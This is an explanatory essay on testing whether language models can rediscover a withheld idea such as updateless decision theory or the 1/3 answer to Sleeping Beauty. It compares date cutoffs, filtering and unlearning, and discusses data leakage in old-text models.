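# Removing one idea from a language model's training data, instead of everything after a date, to test whether the model can rediscover it

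## What is a rediscovery test, and what would removing one idea mean?

A rediscovery test withholds a known advance, called the target idea, from an AI model's training and then checks whether the model arrives at it. The target idea can be a physical theory, a theorem or a philosophical argument. People have already found it, so the testers know roughly what to look for, and if they have kept it out of the training properly, the model cannot simply repeat it. Testers usually withhold the idea by training the model only on text from before the idea existed. A less explored method is to remove only the target idea from a modern body of text. That idea could be updateless decision theory (a theory of rational choice) or an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem (a puzzle about probability).

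A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, which software splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). Training improves the model's predictions by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learns from the corpus. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of texts. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into a usable assistant, including fine-tuning.

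Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe both stages for a model with 13 billion weights. They pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They then began post-training with instructions and responses they had generated from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and similar books, because ready-made chat data would have introduced modern knowledge. Any rediscovery test must likewise keep the idea out of both stages, since the model could learn it in either.

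### Hassabis's question

Demis Hassabis, who cofounded and runs the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of the rediscovery test. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein put forward in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*). According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis added that a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind.

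The idea for such a test is somewhat older than the summit. A profile in TIME (2025) mentions a test in which a system would have only the information that Einstein had. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis puts the cutoff at 1910 and says of present systems, "For now, the answer is clearly no." Several groups have since trained models on old text alone, and according to 张, these models remain well short of an Einstein-like breakthrough.

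Moving the cutoff from 1910 to 1911 changes how much the model has to work out for itself. With either cutoff, the corpus could include special relativity, from 1905, and Einstein's 1907 observation that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. Only the later cutoff could also include his 1911 paper on how gravity bends light. A rediscovery test measures whether a model can get from what the corpus contains to the target idea, and small decisions about the corpus can make that much easier.

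Hassabis likes the test because it requires a kind of creativity he thinks today's systems lack. They can solve very hard problems that someone else has set, but he doubts they can come up with a deep conjecture of their own. He considers finding the right question the hardest part of science. This complicates the design of a rediscovery test, because a tester who gives the model a clearly stated problem has already done some of the discovering.

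Researchers can test for rediscovery without withholding any training data. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues reword landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles, remove the field's vocabulary, and check whether existing models can reconstruct the technical solution. This takes far less compute than training a new model. But the solution may still be in the model's weights, and the model may recognise a famous problem under its new wording, so a correct answer could be recall. Rewording the question therefore cannot guarantee rediscovery, in which the model reasons to the idea from material that does not contain it.

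### Why test philosophy this way?

Much of the interest in a philosophical version of the test comes from a worry about AI's uneven abilities. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and decision theory, thinks AI may become very good at science and technology well before it becomes good at philosophy. In an interview, the research organisation Forethought asked him whether the philosophical and strategic competence of frontier AI must lag dangerously behind its raw ability in coding, maths and science.

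Dai expects a lag because people understand how science and mathematics work much better than how philosophy works. Mathematicians can point to proof and scientists to experiment, and theorists have written down formal models of ideal scientific inference. Nobody has produced anything comparable for philosophy. Philosophers' methods also look different, at least on the surface, so Dai finds it suspicious to assume that the same AI techniques will work equally well in both. Ordinary training practice gives this some support, since developers can automatically reward code that passes its tests but have no such check for a theory of rational choice. The lag would matter most if AI systems made decisions that depend on philosophical questions, such as how to respond to threats or how to weigh the welfare of AIs, too quickly for people to think the questions through.

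Philosophical competence may, however, simply come with general ability. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues by analogy with evolution that this is a real possibility. Natural selection favoured a general capacity to reason, and philosophical ability was a by-product. Training aimed at superintelligence might have the same side effect. The essay also includes the objection that careful reasoning may only make a set of beliefs coherent, so that a system that starts from bad beliefs ends up consistent but wrong. Bentham's Bulldog gives maybe 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and rates current models as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. These are one philosopher's impressions, and they do not settle whether Dai's lag is real.

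An ordinary exam would not settle it either, because philosophers do not agree on the answers. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that 1/3 is the right answer to Sleeping Beauty, then invites readers who disagree to substitute another example. An examiner who marked 1/3 as correct would be testing whether the test-taker agrees with one side of the dispute.

The same essay describes two ways around this. In one, human philosophers grade an AI on the quality of its reasoning and ignore its conclusions, and the AIs that do best then grade their successors. In the other, which the essay credits to Carl Shulman, developers find out which habits of reasoning do best on checkable questions, then trust AIs with those habits on uncheckable ones. The first plan works only as long as graders can recognise philosophy better than their own. The second assumes that habits of reasoning that work in science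 also work in philosophy, which Dai doubts.

Past advances are attractive as test items because a grader can check whether a model's proposal matches a known idea without deciding whether the idea is true. Philosophers may still dispute whether updateless decision theory is correct, but we can say fairly precisely what the theory is and judge whether a model has proposed the same thing. However, someone who considers the theory a mistake will not take its reinvention as evidence that a model finds philosophical truths. They might still grant that inventing it took philosophical skill, and that kind of skill is a large part of what Dai fears will be missing.

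### Counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai himself proposed updateless decision theory, in 2009. The easiest way to see what it recommends is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

A predictor, known to foresee people's choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You know these rules, and the coin has landed tails. Should you pay?

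Consider the two available policies from the standpoint of someone who has not yet seen the coin:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $0 = $0

Paying is a much better policy than refusing. But once you have seen the coin land tails, paying loses you $100 that you would keep by refusing. You can no longer get the $10,000, because that depended on the coin landing heads.

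In standard theories of rational choice, the agent updates first and then chooses. It learns that the coin landed tails, gives heads a probability of zero, compares −$100 with $0, and refuses to pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory instead considers complete policies, meaning rules that assign an action to each thing it might observe. It ranks them by expected value using the probabilities it had before observing anything, then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what it actually observed. The observation determines which action the policy prescribes, but the agent doesn't use it to re-rank the policies. Here the best policy is to pay on tails, so the agent pays.

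One argument for paying is that almost anyone would sign a binding contract, before the toss, to pay on tails. The updateless agent gets the same benefit without a contract. The result also doesn't depend on a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever kind of agent it faces. The payer then expects 0.5 × *q* × $10,000 − $50, and the refuser, whom the predictor sometimes mistakes for a payer, expects 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × $10,000. The payer expects more whenever *q* is above 0.505, which is barely better than guessing.

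The argument against paying is that you hand over $100 knowing you will get nothing for it. Even if a contract would have been worth signing yesterday, it does not follow that you should act today as though you had signed it. The two sides disagree about whether a rational choice should maximise expected value as it stood before the evidence came in or as it stands afterwards. More arithmetic will not settle this, because both sides accept all of the arithmetic above.

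The target idea in a rediscovery test is therefore the rule that produces the answer, together with the reason for adopting it. The answer "pay" is not enough, because a model has only two options and might choose that one by luck or from a trained habit of being agreeable. Describing the mugging to the model also gives it the hard case that makes the rule look necessary, so finding the rule from there is easier than finding it unprompted.

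### Sleeping Beauty

The second example is about belief. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday and the experiment ends. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the procedure but cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

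The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes that favours tails over heads. On Sunday she gave heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair, and she was already certain that she would wake at least once however it landed. Without new evidence, she has no reason to change that probability. The other 1/2 goes to tails, and if she divides it evenly between the two days, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday get 1/4 each.

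The case for 1/3 starts from the three wakings that might be taking place: heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday, and tails-and-Tuesday. If the coin landed tails, she can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so the two tails wakings are equally probable. Now suppose she learns that it is Monday. The experimenters could just as well toss the coin that night, since the result makes no difference until Tuesday, and she should surely give an untossed fair coin a 1/2 chance of heads. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Monday. This makes all three wakings equally probable, and since their probabilities add up to 1, heads gets 1/3. This matches the frequencies, since 1,000 runs of the experiment would produce about 500 wakings after heads and about 1,000 after tails.

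Each answer has an uncomfortable consequence. If Beauty starts at 1/2 with the even split above and then learns that it is Monday, the usual updating rule raises her probability of heads to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. If she answers 1/3, her probability of heads has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday because of an event she was certain would happen.

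The price at which Beauty breaks even on a bet on heads depends on how often she buys a ticket. Suppose that at every waking she can buy, for a price *p*, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. After heads, she buys one ticket and gains 1 − *p*. After tails, she buys two worthless tickets and loses 2*p*. She breaks even on average when 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 × 2*p*, which gives *p* = 1/3. If she can buy only one ticket per experiment, the break-even price is 1/2. Defenders of 1/2 can therefore say that the first price reflects how often she buys, not how confident she should be.

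The Sleeping Beauty problem has two popular answers, 1/2 and 1/3, so a model that replies only "1/3" gives weak evidence of rediscovery. The test would have to remove an argument for an answer, such as the one from three equally probable wakings. The puzzle itself would stay in the training data, or the tester would state it in the question.

### Two ways to withhold an idea, and two ways to remove one

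A date cutoff means training only on text written before a chosen date. To withhold updateless decision theory this way, developers would discard everything from 2009 onwards, including a vast amount of unrelated writing on programming, mathematics and economics. With a cutoff, they do not have to judge which texts contain the idea, but the model knows less, and if it fails, the reason may be its general weakness. Targeted removal takes out the idea and keeps the rest of the modern corpus, so the model should be about as capable as its contemporaries and a failure should be more informative. However, the developers must decide where the idea begins and ends, and the later writing they keep may have been influenced by it.

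Targeted removal can happen before or after training. Filtering means deleting texts from the corpus before developers train the model. The deleted texts can't affect the weights, but each new target idea requires a new filtered corpus and another round of pretraining, which is expensive for a large model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned something. Testers could repeat this for many ideas at a fraction of the cost, and Robert Yang has proposed a rediscovery test based on it. Both methods are open to leakage, where the target idea reaches the model despite the removal. A filter can miss a paraphrase, and unlearning can leave the idea in the weights while suppressing only the usual ways of retrieving it. A model that then produced the idea from what remained would appear to have discovered it.

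## What does a date cutoff cost, and what does it leave in?

Several groups have now trained language models on old text alone, so we can roughly estimate how much a date cutoff weakens a model. These models are far weaker than modern ones, but a good part of the weakness comes from poor scans and a shortage of text, which have little to do with what people knew at the time. Most of the models' training data also included some text from after the cutoff.

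### Models trained on old text

When Levine and colleagues released talkie in April 2026, it was the largest model of its kind they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They ended the corpus at 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

To measure the effect of old text, the researchers also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models do about equally well on basic language understanding and on work with numbers. On tests of knowledge, talkie is well behind, but the gap roughly halved when the researchers dropped the many questions about things that did not exist in 1930. They suspect the rest comes from badly transcribed text and the different mix of subjects in old publications.

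Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software has to transcribe every page from a scan, and older software often produces gibberish. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts made-up modern facts into the old text, which is worse than gibberish for a rediscovery test.

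In a further experiment, closer to a test of invention, they showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming set. The correct solutions were all either one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That is a very small step beyond anything in the corpus, and the models get slowly better at the task as they grow.

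In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. They compared it with other models on two standard tests. ARC-Easy consists of multiple-choice questions in school science, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage.

| Model | Latest text | Weights | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
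|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

On these tests talkie scores about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many weights. But the tests are in modern English, which puts the models trained on old text at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues therefore selected HellaSwag items on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in old-fashioned prose. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and talkie's from 51.2% to 52.3%. The rewriting may have made some items harder for all the models. Even so, ordinary benchmarks seem to exaggerate how much reasoning ability a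 model loses when it is trained only on old text.

Michael Hla attempted the rediscovery test itself with GPT-1900, the third old-text model in the table. He trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens, then prompted it with the experimental findings that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. He saw glimpses of the right intuitions but considered the model too small to do anything meaningful.

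Hla also compared several cutoffs using CORE, a combined score on a range of language tasks, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect result. The pre-1900 model scored 0.14, a pre-1905 model 0.16, a pre-1964 model 0.19 and a model trained on the modern web 0.26. These differences can't be attributed to the cutoff dates alone, because the amount of training text changes too. Hla's notes to the pre-1905 model, *GPT-1905* (released under his account name, mhla), put its corpus at about 40 billion tokens, nearly twice what GPT-1900 had, so the five extra years explain at most part of the improvement.

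Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger successor to talkie in the summer of 2026, at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, but in mid-September their page still listed it as planned. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much better than talkie but still years behind the systems whose creativity Hassabis doubts.

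### What gets past the date

A date cutoff works only if the documents are dated correctly. When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws. It gave the wrong year for two of them, so it seems to have learned this material imperfectly, but no text from 1930 could have supplied the answer. Talkie has also learned some details about the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

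This happened even though the researchers had filtered the corpus with a classifier that detects word sequences typical of later writing. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a modern document, which then enters the corpus as an old one. A correctly dated book can also contain later text if an editor has since added an introduction or footnotes.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to misleading catalogue dates. A catalogue may date a journal or other series by the year it began, so every later volume gets the date of the first. One volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882, describes the republic of Czecho-Slovakia, founded in 1918. A volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789, mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and an early version of the model explained that Act. They have not found the source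 of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

In addition to using a date cutoff, Hla dropped every document that mentioned Einstein, since a text from before 1900 has almost no reason to name him. This small targeted removal works because one surname identifies so many of the unwanted texts, but it did not catch everything. In mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the notes to another version of the model, Hla writes that the standard one "includes some post-1900 data". He trained a separate version to exclude it.

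Leaks of this kind are hard to detect by testing the finished model. One method is to measure how well a model predicts short descriptions of historical events, assuming it will do worse on events missing from its training data. Luo and colleagues found that the standard GPT-1900 base model needed about 40% more bits per byte of text for events after its cutoff than for events before it, much the same increase as for talkie. By this measure, GPT-1900 looks as if it was trained only on text from before its cutoff, although Hla says that some later text got in. The test can miss such leaks because a few stray documents hardly affect an average over hundreds of events.

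Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. Under their strict criterion, a model had to give the right year and add something correct that was not in the question. The chat version of talkie met this criterion for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and 0.0% of events after it, rounded to one decimal place. But the test missed leaks that talkie's developers knew about, including the Roosevelt answer, perhaps because talkie's knowledge of the leaked events is too garbled to meet the criterion. TypewriterLM recalled at most 6.2% of the events before its own cutoff, so its failure to recall later events is only weak evidence that they were absent from its training data.

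A historian may be able to tolerate one leaked fact in a thousand. But a rediscovery test depends on keeping out one particular idea, and that idea may have leaked even if the average leak rate is low.

### Modern ideas in post-training

Modern ideas can still enter in the later stages of training, even if the corpus is perfectly dated. After teaching talkie to follow instructions from old manuals, Levine and colleagues had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate its answers, and trained talkie towards the ones with higher ratings. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They then fine-tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after the process.

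A preference for lists would not spoil a rediscovery test, but the same mechanism could also leak the target idea. A modern grader has read about that idea, and if it rates answers higher when they lean towards the idea, training will gradually push the model towards it, even if no document states it. The risk is especially high when testers reward a model for good physics or good philosophy, because what the grader considers a good answer depends on what people have discovered since the cutoff.

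Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM. They built every training answer from a pre-1913 passage and rejected any answer with words that were not in the passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". A modern model still wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked, and a modern model helped choose which examples to keep. This is about as strict as anyone has been, and it did not badly weaken the model. In a comparison on 376 suitable prompts, one version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, which was trained on answers that modern models wrote freely.

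### Cutoffs at 1999 and 2008

Relativity is a convenient target for models of this kind because so much text from before 1905 is out of copyright. The philosophical examples are much more recent. Adam Elga published his argument for answering 1/3 to the Sleeping Beauty problem in 2000, and Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, so the obvious cutoffs are the ends of 1999 and 2008.

Models with exactly those cutoffs exist because financial economists needed them. An economist testing whether a language model could have predicted stock returns in 2010 must not use one trained on newspapers from 2011. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two small models trained for every year from 1999 to 2024: ChronoBERT, which fills in missing words, and ChronoGPT, which continues a text. The researchers trained the first pair on several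 passes through 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, then used another 65 billion tokens to update the models year by year to 2024.

A model with a cutoff in 1999 had less than a thirtieth as much training text as talkie, whose text all dates from before 1931. Old books are free to use, but most books and newspapers from 1931 to 1999 are still under copyright, and little of that writing was ever on the open web. The 1999 model's training data included only high-quality text from open sources. A developer with licences for books, newspapers and academic journals could collect much more, and could add the pre-1931 material as well.

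The test results for these models are somewhat encouraging. On GLUE, a set of tasks about grammar, paraphrase and simple inference, the 1999 ChronoBERT scored 84.7 and the 2024 ChronoBERT scored 85.5, so twenty-five more years of text made almost no difference to sentence understanding. But inventing a decision theory requires much more than understanding sentences, and the models in this first series had fewer than 150 million weights, about a hundredth as many as talkie. A text-generating model of that size can barely sustain an argument for a paragraph.

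He and colleagues also checked for leaks by asking each ChronoBERT who became president after various elections. No model correctly named a future president in his first term, which they take as a sign that the corpus is clean. This evidence is weak because the 1999 model also failed on a past election. It answered that Roosevelt won in 1992, even though its training data covered the 1990s and Bill Clinton had been president for most of that decade. Since the model could not name the sitting president, it probably would not have named the next one even if the corpus had contained a leak.

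In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale, training a model with 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of FineWeb in date order and saving a copy at the end of each year. They conclude that excluding future text sacrifices very little performance, and they attribute the weakness of earlier cutoff models mostly to their small size.

Kelly and colleagues' own results are more mixed. On seven common-sense tests, their best model, the copy from the end of 2024, averaged 58.1%, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of the same size. It came close on HellaSwag (72.2% against 76.0%) but was far behind on ARC-Easy (54.4% against 81.8%). They also compare their series with another yearly family, *DatedGPT* (2026), whose 2024 model scored 53.2% on HellaSwag. Their scores show that training in date order can produce a decent model,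 but because the 2024 copy had missed hardly any history, they don't show how good a model would be if trained without anything written since 2008. Kelly and colleagues could not have tested that with their corpus, FineWeb, which begins in 2013.

None of these projects has produced a large model with a cutoff at 1999 or 2008. Anyone who wants one will have to assemble the corpus first, and web pages, like old books with later footnotes, can contain text written after their listed date. A blog post about a decision puzzle may be correctly dated 2008 but have comments added over several years. If a developer downloads the page today and files it under the date of the post, the 2008 corpus could include a reader's explanation of updateless decision theory from 2011. Copies of the page saved at the time would solve this problem where they exist.

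Fine-tuning data needs similar care. Kelly and colleagues removed examples that referred to real events after the cutoff, which makes sense for forecasting markets. The same filter would be much less effective at removing a philosophical idea, because an example can describe how to choose between policies without mentioning any event or date.

A cutoff based on a publication date can also remove too little or too much. People argued about the Sleeping Beauty problem in an internet puzzle group in 1999, before Elga's paper was published, so a cutoff at the end of that year might leave in some of the reasoning it is supposed to withhold. Vladimir Nesov introduced the counterfactual mugging puzzle in 2009, the same year that updateless decision theory appeared, so a cutoff at the end of 2008 removes both, and the tester would have to supply the puzzle in the question.

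### Why use a cutoff at all?

A date cutoff removes texts that nobody would have thought to look for, which is very hard to do any other way. Once an idea is public, it can change how people choose examples, what they treat as obvious and which questions they ask, often in texts that never mention it. Nobody could list all of these traces, but if the dates are right, a cutoff removes them anyway, because an idea can only influence what people write after someone has had it.

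The cutoff also keeps everything Dai could have read before 2009, including early work that came close to his theory. That material belongs in the corpus because the test is whether a model can get from what was available to what came next. Targeted removal could take out some of it, including ideas that a discoverer would need.

A date cutoff's mistakes are also easier to deal with than those made in removing a single idea. When a cutoff leaks, the cause is usually a document that has the wrong date or was added to later, and an investigator can look for both. Luo and colleagues could trace a surprising answer back to a particular series and see which rule had let it through. It is much harder to tell where a hint of updateless reasoning in a 2019 economics textbook came from, because the author might have learned it from Dai, from someone influenced by Dai, or from neither.

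For these reasons, a success would be very informative. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the forecasts of its yearly models as a conservative lower bound, meaning the accuracy that remains when a model can't draw on the future. The same reasoning applies to rediscovery. If a model with a clean 2008 cutoff produced updateless decision theory, a modern model with far more knowledge and skill could presumably do at least as well on a problem of similar difficulty.

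The older the idea, the more training data a date cutoff removes. Every model's training data already ends at some date, so testers can try an advance published last month on the strongest model available without removing anything. A cutoff at the end of 2008 would remove nearly all the code on GitHub, which opened that year, and everything on MathOverflow, where mathematicians have answered one another's questions since 2009. A model may well learn how to complete a long argument from such material.

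## What has to be removed for an idea to be gone?

Before testers choose a filter or an unlearning method, they have to decide which texts belong to the target idea. The model can copy the idea from what is left if they remove too little, but removing too much also takes away the knowledge a discoverer would have started from. In that case, the model's failure to rediscover the idea gives little evidence of its ability.

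### Yang's forget-closure

Robert Yang, an independent researcher, has made the most explicit attempt to define what must go. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes making a trained model unlearn a known scientific result and then having it derive the result again. ("Ablation" means disabling one part of a system to see what the rest can do without it.) He calls everything the model must unlearn the forget-closure of the target. It has five parts:

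- direct statements of the target, including proofs of it and code that implements it
- paraphrases with the same meaning
- intermediate lemmas (smaller results on the way to a larger one) and other building blocks that entail the target
- "multi-hop" chains of reasoning, in which several facts lead to the target when someone combines them
- same-answer sets, meaning different formulations that produce equivalent outputs

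Yang wants the information gone from the weights, so it is not enough for the model to stop mentioning it. He proposes that testers question the model on paraphrases, chains and same-answer sets, and search its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) for features related to the target. They would also run a relearning test to see whether a little fine-tuning or prompting brings the target back, and use unrelated benchmarks to check whether the unlearning has damaged the model's general ability.

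In the re-derivation trial, the model gets axioms and tools from outside the forget-closure and tries to produce the target in a form that software can check. Yang suggests first piloting this with a moderately difficult theorem in number theory or combinatorics, where a program such as Lean or Isabelle would check the proof. He suggests another pilot with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way of finding a word in a long text, where hidden test cases would check the model's program. He thinks testers could later do the same for an equation in physics or a synthesis route in chemistry.

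Yang's position paper reports no experiments, although other researchers have run similar ones on algorithms. He has not written out the forget-closure of any actual result. He expects even small pilots to be decisive, because success would show that a model can construct knowledge and failure would expose a limit of current systems. But failure would show this only if the testers left the model enough knowledge to rediscover the idea, and his definition makes that hard to guarantee.

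### Where should the cut fall?

To derive a theorem, a model needs premises that together entail it. But the forget-closure includes those premises, along with the chains that lead to the theorem. Testers must therefore either remove the whole closure, which leaves the model nothing to derive the theorem from, or keep the premises and remove only part of the closure.

Yang avoids this by stipulating that the permitted axioms are not part of the closure. That is sensible, but a theorem is provable only because the axioms entail it, so the axioms fit his description of a building block as well as any lemma does. He gives no rule for telling axioms from lemmas. Testers can at least use a standard list of axioms in formal mathematics, but philosophers have no such list for theories of rational choice.

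Yang's algorithm pilot has a similar problem. Suppose a program is searching for ABABC and has matched ABAB, but the next letter doesn't match. The last two letters it matched, AB, are also the first two letters of ABABC, so it can continue from there without starting again. The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm stores this information in a table called the prefix function, which has an entry for each position in the search word. Thinking of that table is a large part of the invention. Yang would have the model forget all the prerequisite explanations and then work from first principles, for example by "reasoning about prefix functions". The test is hard if the model has to come up with the prefix function itself, but much easier if the prompt supplies it.

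Chains of reasoning make it hard to decide what to remove. Suppose the target follows from A and B together but from neither alone. Testers can remove A or B, so that the model has to rediscover the missing one. Or they can keep both and remove only the texts that connect them, so that the model has to notice the connection. This last option may be closest to what the original discoverer did, but the definition gives no reason to prefer it.

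So testers need a rule for what to remove. One candidate, the statement rule, is to remove every text that states the conclusion, regardless of wording or author, and keep the rest. A careful reader can apply this rule to one document at a time. However, it keeps texts that go through the whole argument and stop just before the conclusion. It also keeps downstream traces, which are texts that never state the idea but would read differently if nobody had found it.

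Alternatively, testers could remove whatever people wrote because of the discovery. This influence rule comes closest to imitating a date cutoff, since it removes downstream traces and keeps early work that came near the idea. But it is often impossible to tell from a text whether the discovery influenced it. The rule would also keep a full statement of the idea by someone who found it independently, because the first discovery did not influence that statement.

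A step rule is closer to Yang's lemmas. Testers list the steps that lead from earlier knowledge to the target and remove them. Removing more steps makes the test harder. But people who already know the answer write the list, and a discoverer may have taken a different route. The steps may also be much older than the target and used throughout the corpus.

Combining these rules looks better than using any one alone. Testers would remove every statement of the idea, by any author, and as much as they can of what people wrote because of it, but would keep the steps its discoverer already had. For updateless decision theory, this settles many cases but leaves some difficult ones.

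### Updateless decision theory

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) is the obvious text to start from. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has source code S, receives an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. It cares about how certain programs run, some of which call S, and the physical universe can be treated as one of these programs. The algorithm chooses the Y that maximises

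Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of how all the programs run, P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y on input X, and U(E) is how good the history is. Dai himself points out that the algorithm never sets a program's probability to zero in response to an observation. His first example is counterfactual mugging, which he writes as a short Python program.

Dai added the name "updateless decision theory" to the post later, in a note. The post also lacks the ranking of complete policies now associated with the theory. Its 2009 algorithm chooses an output only for the input it has actually received. Dai changed this in February 2010, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page that Issa Rice began. The change matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, win a prize only if one picks A and the other picks B. An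 agent that ranks policies can choose "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", and both copies will follow it. An agent that considers only what to do as number 1 has no such plan. Testers must decide which version they want the model to find, but they have to remove both, because a reader of the later version could easily state the earlier one.

Explanations of the theory must also be removed, and they share little vocabulary. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, uses function notation to describe computing the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, finding the best one, and applying it to whatever input arrives. The *Updateless Decision Theory* entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the post, defines the best policy as the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by the agent's prior beliefs. *Another attempt to explain UDT*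 (2010) teaches the reader to think "You're all your copies at once." A comment under Dai's post describes an agent that does whatever its creator would have entered in a giant table of the best response to every input. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the theory's recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self.

The clearest case of the same idea in other words is *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), a paper by an academic philosopher. It starts with a puzzle that involves no predictor. Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she decides about the other pieces, accepting one more leaves her better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing every piece would have left her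 with 0.

Meacham's remedy, cohesive decision theory, is to rank complete strategies by

Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

and then perform the act that the best strategy picks out. CS is the strategy, ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial confidence that following it leads to outcome w, and iu(w) is the initial value of w. Apart from Dai's treatment of the agent as an algorithm, this is very nearly updateless decision theory. It has to go under any rule that removes the idea itself, even if Meacham had never heard of Dai.

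Newcomb's problem can stay in the training data, since Robert Nozick discussed it in 1969, forty years before Dai's post. In the problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which always contains $1,000. A nearly perfect predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice cannot change what is already inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so usually get the million.

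A variant in the same literature comes much closer to the target idea. Meacham describes a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in which you can see into both boxes before you choose. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both take the two boxes, so the predictor usually leaves them with $1,000. Someone who would take only the first box, whatever they saw in it, would usually get the million. Gibbard and Harper used the case to argue that appealing to an agent's wealth can support theories that seem crazy. Philosophers had therefore described what an updateless agent would do long before Dai's post, though they presented it as a warning. Leaving this variant in the training data would give the model a strong hint.

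In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended exactly this behaviour in functional decision theory. As Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, they think a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent, so they approve of taking one box even when both are transparent. This theory is a close relative of Dai's and has to go. So does *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report that presents its proposal as the version of updateless and functional decision theory for anthropic problems. (These are problems about what to conclude from one's own existence or position in the world.)

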